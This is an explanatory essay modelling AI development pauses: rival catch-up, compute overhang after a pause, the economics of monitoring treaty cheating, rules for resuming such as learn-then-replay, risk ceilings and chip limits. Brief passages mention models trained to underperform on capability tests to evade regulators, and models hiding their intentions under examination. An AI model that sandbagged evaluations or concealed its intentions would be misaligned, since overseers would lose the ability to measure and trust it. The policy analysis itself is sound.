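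In this calculation, the follower's own research is only as fast as the leader's would be at the same level of capability with 1.7% of the leader's compute. That is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's record of inventing methods, even if DeepSeek also borrowed heavily. If diffusion supplied 41% of the follower's progress instead, a halted leader would stay ahead for 7.6 months, or for six months with no diffusion. The AI Futures Project's estimate of a year could therefore be too long.

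A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead indefinitely if it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. In the simple example, that takes only 0.2 units a month. In Gan's full model, the leader has to use about 0.86% of its compute for capability research. At that speed, though, the lead shrinks almost to nothing, so the leader would have no time to react to a surprise.

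Diffusion also affects the size of the later jump. If China needed a year to catch up, a year-long American pause would hold back the world's strongest model for the whole year, and the overhang would be about as large as after a worldwide pause. If China advanced quickly on its own, the strongest model would keep improving and the later jump would be smaller. The two main objections to a one-sided pause, that rivals catch up and that capabilities jump afterward, therefore partly offset each other.

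### The danger from a rival that keeps going

A country that pauses alone reduces only the danger from its own AI. Gan calculates the probability of a catastrophe caused by either country when the follower races and learns about safety half as fast as the leader. In the middle column of the table, the danger from both countries ends when the first country completes the takeoff period, for example because it can then defend against the other's AI. In the last column, the other country's AI remains dangerous until that country finishes too.

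| What the leader does | Danger ends when the first country finishes | Danger ends only when both finish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months at the start and moves research compute to safety | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months at the start and uses all compute for customers | 71% | 96% |
| Slows down whenever monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
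| Does its research with older models | 87% | 97% |

The large benefit of a one-sided pause with safety research depends on the leader being able to neutralize the rival's AI after finishing first. Gan assumes this in his main results but doesn't show how a country would do it.

The last two rules would make the leader's AI safer if the leader had no rival, but with a rival they make a catastrophe more likely. They slow the leader mostly near the end of the takeoff period, so the follower can catch up when models are most dangerous. Any one-sided slowdown that starts after a late dangerous-capability finding has this problem.

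### A pause that both countries join

If both countries pause and keep to the agreement, the gap in capability doesn't change. But compute keeps growing, so either country could advance faster if it secretly broke the agreement. In the simple example, the follower's own research would add 0.2 units a month at the start of the pause. In Gan's scenario, compute growth doubles research speed every year, so after two years the same follower could add 0.8 units a month from its own research, plus 0.8 from diffusion. It would catch up in about five months instead of 12.

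In Gan's full model, the leader starts with 12 months to detect a secret advance and restart its own program before the follower passes it. That time falls to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two. An inspection system that takes ten months to find a secret program would be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later, even though the visible gap between the two countries hadn't changed.

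Gan then asks whether the countries would still want the agreement. In arbitrary units, he gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if the other doesn't respond in time, but only 1.0 if the other does, because both then race. A 32% chance of detection in time is enough to make cheating no better than complying. As the time to respond gets shorter, inspectors have to work faster to keep the chance at 32%, which costs more. Neither country will pay more than 1.5 for inspections, the amount it gains from cooperating instead of racing.

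| Months since the pause began | Months a cheating follower needs to draw level | Cost of enough monitoring for each country | Gain left after paying for it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The gain ends at month 18.9, when a follower that cheated would need 6.89 months to catch up. After that, both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring.

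Even before that date, the monitoring only removes the incentive to cheat. A country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. To reduce that to 10%, governments would need, from the first day, about three and a half times as much monitoring as either government would pay for.

### What the date depends on

Nearly every input to this calculation is a judgment or an assumption.

- The length of the takeoff period, the follower's lag and its catch-up time all come from the AI Futures Project.
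- Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause. If a pause dried up investment, the time to respond would shrink more slowly.
- Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration. He says no evidence guides the values he puts on a country's survival and on its control over AI.
- The follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that time also shrank as compute grew, cooperation could end at month 12.4.
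- The leader loses its strategic position as soon as the follower passes it. In the model, though, the leader would still finish the takeoff period first, even if it waited out a full 36-month pause while the follower cheated.

The date depends heavily on these inputs. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could last until at least month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, the countries would never agree. If compute doubled every three months, cooperation would end at month 10.9. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months even at the start, which is too fast for an agreement at Gan's original monitoring cost.

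The payoffs are also based on much lower probabilities of catastrophe than the rest of the scenario. With the scenario's own probabilities, cooperation works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart, so threatening to restart wouldn't deter the follower.

The general result is more reliable than the specific date. If compute grows during a pause, a secret program that starts later will need less time to reach the frozen frontier, which leaves less time to respond. Without that growth, the time to respond wouldn't shrink. Stored compute that could cause a jump in capabilities after a pause can therefore also help end the pause early.

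The AI Futures Project calls unused compute "dry tinder" that could lead to a very fast takeoff once a pause agreement dissolves. If a pause began at the start of the takeoff period and collapsed at month 18.9, research would resume at about three times its original speed. By Gan's date formula, the leader would then complete the takeoff period in about 8.3 months instead of 18.

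## How a pause ends, and rules that prevent a jump

A pause can collapse, but governments or developers could also set an end date, wait until they have met a safety condition, change their minds, or never resume development. The size of any jump afterward depends largely on what developers are allowed to do once the pause ends.

### Five ways a pause could end

If a pause has a fixed end date, developers can time chip deliveries, prepare data and plan a very large first run for that date, and then all start in the same week. They would also resume whether or not anybody had solved the problem that led to the pause.

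Ending a pause only when developers meet a safety condition makes its end harder to predict and a rush harder to prepare. But if meeting the condition removes all limits, the rush starts later. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, suggests conditions for lifting its restrictions that include a years-long record of solving alignment problems, established agreement on which methods work for superintelligence, and a globally monitored project that develops AI cautiously. The project would also govern how development resumes, since it could replace a race. Carlsmith expects that countries will find it difficult to run safety evaluations together and approve further development without sharing their algorithms. He adds that they may have to settle these questions quickly if a halt can't hold for long.

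A political reversal would probably be more abrupt. A government that repeals a pause because it fears losing a race has little reason to loosen the limits slowly.

Evasion can begin on the first day of a pause. As methods improve, any compute kept outside the rules can produce more capable AI, and other countries have less time to respond. MIRI's draft treaty acknowledges that leaders might have to weigh the risk that a secret project succeeds against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. If they abandoned it, the open race would start with everything that had built up during the pause.

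Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar has proposed a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. A ban that held forever would cause no jump, but people would never get the benefits of more capable AI.

### Whether fear of a jump could make a pause permanent

One critic of long pauses argued in 2023 that the overhang could keep a pause from ending. The longer developers wait, the more chips and methods build up, and the bigger the jump when they resume. Governments can foresee this, so they may extend the pause, which makes the jump even bigger. They may also never get the proof of safety they want, because a model could hide its intentions even under close examination.

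The critic estimated a 10% to 50% chance of legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no predictable end date. The critic thought that keeping such a ban for several decades would probably require a worldwide police state, because better chips and methods would eventually make dangerous AI cheap to train.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts took a different view in November 2026, that a very long stop is unlikely. Her view is compatible with the lower end of the critic's range. The company pauses of 2026 lasted only weeks, which fits her view, but temporary bans that governments write into law have tended to last.

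The critic's argument is strongest if governments can only keep the whole pause or lift all of it. Even a reader who disagreed with *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay against pausing, accepted that a temporary pause makes a fast takeoff more likely if governments then remove all limits. Governments could instead loosen the limits slowly, an option the critic mentioned but thought might have much the same effect as an indefinite ban. That would be true if loosening took decades, but governments can loosen limits much faster than that and still prevent a jump.

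### Learning first, then repeating the original path

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan proposes a rule called learn-then-replay. It relies on research speed depending on the amount of compute used for research, not the share. In his scenario, compute doubles every six months, and half of it normally goes to capability research.

1. For 12 months, developers put all their compute into safety research. Capabilities stay the same while compute grows fourfold.
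2. Capability research then resumes with 12.5% of compute instead of 50%. An eighth of four units is half a unit, so researchers have exactly as much compute as they had at the same point on the original path.
3. The share stays at 12.5% while compute keeps growing at its usual rate. Each month after the restart therefore matches the same month of the original path, and every level of capability arrives exactly a year late.

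For a pause of *d* months, the share that repeats the original pace is:

50% × 4^(−d/12)

This gives 25% after six months and about 3% after two years.

If developers returned to their usual 50% after the 12-month pause, the climb would take 11.2 months. At 12.5%, it takes the full 18 months. The pause and the stored chips are the same in both cases, so the jump comes entirely from the rule for resuming.

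The remaining 87.5% of compute can go to safety research. Gan asks whether this version can meet two conditions: the chance of catastrophe never exceeds about 4.9% a month, and no level of capability arrives more than 12 months late, because a rival might overtake a slower developer. Learn-then-replay meets both conditions as long as safety research is at least 69% as productive as in his main scenario. At that minimum, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the main scenario. The gap at equal productivity is wider, because full-speed development is more dangerous when safety research is less productive. At half the main scenario's productivity, the full-speed probability is 93.5%. If productivity is below 57% of the main scenario's, no rule can meet both conditions.

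More of this benefit comes from the safety research than from preventing the jump. If nobody learned anything, repeating the original path after the pause would raise the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 75.7%, whereas catching up would lower it to about 70.3%. Preventing the jump is worth more if step hazard grows faster than speed.

Under the plan, customers lose 13% of the value they would otherwise get from AI services over five years. They get nothing for the first 30 months, until the takeoff period ends. Gan nevertheless assumes that compute keeps growing fourfold a year, so investors would have to keep buying chips for companies that sold nothing during those months.

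A version that reduces services less may be more realistic. If safety research is as productive as in the main scenario, developers can keep both promises with only 7.5 months of learning. They use 21% of compute for capability research and about 40% for safety, which leaves about 39% for customers. This version reduces services over five years by 4.1%, but it reduces their value over the first two years by about half. The probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 2% for the version that reduces services more at the same productivity.

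Gan assumes that developers follow the rule, but they would have a strong motive to break it. After a year's pause, any developer could double its research speed by returning to its usual share of compute. The stored chips also remain available if a government repeals the rule. If that happened six months after work resumed, with 12 months of the original path left, developers would finish the remaining work in about seven months.

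### If methods also improved during the pause

Gan's plan assumes that capability research makes no progress during the year of learning. But safety research can produce better methods for raising capabilities, and people outside the paused companies may publish others. With better methods, 12.5% of compute would support more research than the rule was meant to allow.

We can extend Gan's equation by treating better methods as extra research compute. The table shows what would happen after a 12-month pause, using the range of estimates for a year of algorithmic progress.

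| Efficiency gained during the pause | Share of compute that repeats the original pace | Length of the climb if the share stays at 12.5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 12.5% | 18 months |
| 1.7-fold | 7.4% | 15.2 months |
| 3-fold | 4.2% | 12.5 months |
| 10-fold | 1.25% | 7.9 months |

So a regulator that accounted for new chips but not new methods could still see most of a jump. It would also struggle to choose the right share in advance, because estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely and developers couldn't test new methods at full scale during the pause.

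Safety research could also raise capabilities after work resumes. Gan considers a version of his scenario in which a fifth of safety compute also advances capabilities. If developers followed learn-then-replay exactly, with 87.5% of compute in safety, capabilities would rise about 1.5 times as fast as intended. To keep the intended pace, they would have to stop all separate capability research and limit safety research to about 64% of compute.

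The AI Futures Project suggests that regulators instead adjust the share of compute companies may use for research according to how fast capabilities rise, as measured by a combined index that includes some private tests. Companies might train their models to do badly on the tests, but the group thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the models further on the same kinds of task. A bigger difficulty is that a model can be measured only after it exists, so if the first large training run after a pause used a year's worth of new methods at once, the jump would happen before regulators could respond. The first runs after a pause would therefore have to be smaller than the last ones before it.

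### What other rules limit

Most proposed rules limit some of the gains that build up during a pause and leave others alone.

| Rule | What it limits | What could still cause a jump |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum shares of compute for customers and safety | Compute for capability research, and some data | New methods, or a sudden repeal |
| Nine-month lag on models used for AI research | Help from new models | Stored chips and methods |
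| Ceiling on monthly risk | The speed at which developers may use any stored gains | Risk estimates that are too low |
| Training cap that rises gradually | Use of stored chips in large runs | New methods, unless the cap allows for them |
| Limits on chip stocks | Chips | Stored methods and data |
| Restrictions on AI research | Methods | Stored chips, if production continues |

None of these rules directly limits stored money, and a minimum share for customers would probably add to it.

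The AI Futures Project sees a complete pause as a stopgap. Companies would use all their compute to serve outside customers until the government was ready to let them train again under looser rules. The government could then require them, for example, to spend at least 70% of their compute on customers and 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities.

If the capability gains from safety research count as another 5%, Gan's equation gives a climb of about 19 months after a one-year pause at the start, slightly longer than without a pause. After a two-year pause, the same shares would allow a climb of about 12 months, so longer pauses would need stricter minimums. The AI Futures Project would also bar companies from training on customers' data or buying data generated by outside AI systems. It warns that companies might still generate data before a pause to use later, and that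 their staff could keep finding ways to run models more efficiently.

Another of the group's proposals would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This lag would slow the rate at which each new model helps to build the next. If it applied after a year's pause at the start of Gan's scenario, capabilities would rise faster than on the original path for the first few months, because developers would have more chips, and then more slowly near the end. The whole rise would take about 18 months, the same as without a pause or a lag. The slower rise near the end fits the view that time is worth most when models are very capable. However, a model that prompted a year-long pause would already be old enough to use in research when the pause ended.

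Amodei's five principles for legislation, published in November 2026, include speed limits meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement. Common Dreams reports that he suggests making companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a powerful new model to develop the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In the same scenario, a 90-day wait would lengthen the climb after a year's pause from 11.2 months to nearly 15. That would prevent about half of the speedup, provided developers didn't also have a store of new methods.

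Amodei's other principles include safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance their models. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads the five principles as a minimum for effective legislation, so stricter rules could be added to them.

Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that developers estimate how fast they can safely advance and promise not to go faster. It allows an exception if keeping the promise would put a company behind a clearly less careful competitor. A company that paused while its rivals continued might well need that exception as soon as it resumed development.

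### Limiting the risk or the size of training runs

A ceiling on risk works differently because it doesn't depend on how much has built up. Under the AI Futures Project's version, outside assessors would estimate the danger from each company, and the government might require it to stay below 1% a month. In Gan's model, safety knowledge *S* reduces both kinds of hazard. The fastest speed that a ceiling allows is therefore:

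speed = (ceiling × e^S − state hazard) / step hazard per unit of capability

Stored chips and methods don't appear in this formula. Developers are allowed to go faster only if they know more about safety or if models turn out to be less dangerous. If state hazard alone exceeds the ceiling, the company has to restrict its existing model to comply, because stopping work isn't enough.

The ceiling's weakness is that it can require very long delays. Gan's version adds a year to the takeoff period if safety research is as productive as in his main scenario, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. In the last case, the ceiling raises the probability of catastrophe by about 20 percentage points, because people spend so long with dangerous models. When each rule is set to use a year of delay in his main scenario, minimum shares of compute reduce the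 probability of catastrophe by 59 points, while the ceiling reduces it by only 10.5. Minimum shares also do better if safety research is half or a quarter as productive. The ceiling does slightly better, with a reduction of 65 points compared with 63, if safety research triples in productivity as models improve.

A ceiling also depends on good estimates of risk, which are harder to check than shares of compute. The AI Futures Project considers a well-run ceiling ideal, but it expects companies to press assessors for favorable results. It also warns that a government could use these subjective estimates to punish a company it disliked.

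A cap on the size of training runs is also easier to check, and governments could raise it gradually. But if methods improved during the pause, the cap would have to start below the size of the last run before it. With a threefold improvement over a one-year pause, a run of the old size gives three times as much effective compute, so the cap has to start at a third of that size to resume at the old level. With a tenfold improvement, it has to start at a tenth. If chips would normally let the largest runs grow fourfold a year, the cap can then rise at that rate.

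Governments could test the models trained under each compute cap before raising it. If they had underestimated the new methods, they would have a chance to notice before developers used those methods with much more compute.

### International agreements and unused chips

The AI Futures Project worries more about unused compute under international agreements than under domestic rules, because the agreements could last for years or even decades. Its proposal for an agreement between the United States and China is *AI 2040: Plan A*. As Gan describes it in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the two countries would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, inspectors would count chips and audit data centers, and companies could train models only in audited facilities.

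If compute doubled every six months for five years, the countries would end up with 1,024 times as much as they started with. Under Gan's square-root rule, that would make research 32 times as fast. At the 3.3-fold yearly growth Epoch AI measured, they would still have nearly 400 times as much. These figures are extreme, since companies might not keep buying chips that fast during a long pause, but they show why an agreement might have to limit the stock of chips as well as their use.

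The AI Futures Project included what it calls mutually assured compute destruction in Plan A because of the danger of a very fast takeoff after an agreement dissolves. Countries that broke up the agreement would risk losing the chips they had stored. This threat could deter a country from leaving, but it would have to be credible even after one side had started to race. The October 2026 proposal to make only chips that can run existing models would address the problem earlier by keeping most new chips out of training.

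MIRI's draft treaty calls for monitoring chips but doesn't require anyone to stop making them. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Governments would track down existing chips and follow new ones from the factory. Inspectors would then check that people used the chips only for permitted work, such as running existing models.

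The treaty would also ban research that advances AI toward superintelligence or makes the rules harder to verify. MIRI gives three reasons for this.

- At a threefold improvement each year, the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model would keep falling, until ordinary home computers were enough.
- A single discovery can bring years of progress without warning. The Transformer, by one estimate, reduced the compute needed about sevenfold.
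- A completely different approach to AI might need far fewer chips than today's methods.

MIRI estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the banned research. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Developers could use only approved methods for the medium-sized training runs that the treaty still allowed, so an unfamiliar method would be a sign of a violation. Work on AI for particular uses, such as self-driving cars, could continue.

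If these restrictions held, few new methods would build up during the pause. But the restrictions would be much harder to enforce than limits on chips, because research leaves less physical evidence. A discovery made despite the ban could make every stored chip more useful. Chips and methods multiply each other's effects, so limiting only one could still leave a large overhang after a long pause. If methods improved threefold each year, five years would give a 243-fold gain even if nobody made another chip.

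MIRI considered the stricter option of taking existing chips and the factories that make them out of service. A country that broke such an agreement might need a decade or more to build the computing capacity for superintelligence, which would give others much more time to intervene. MIRI chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI, and accepted that a country might then be able to break the agreement and build superintelligence quickly.
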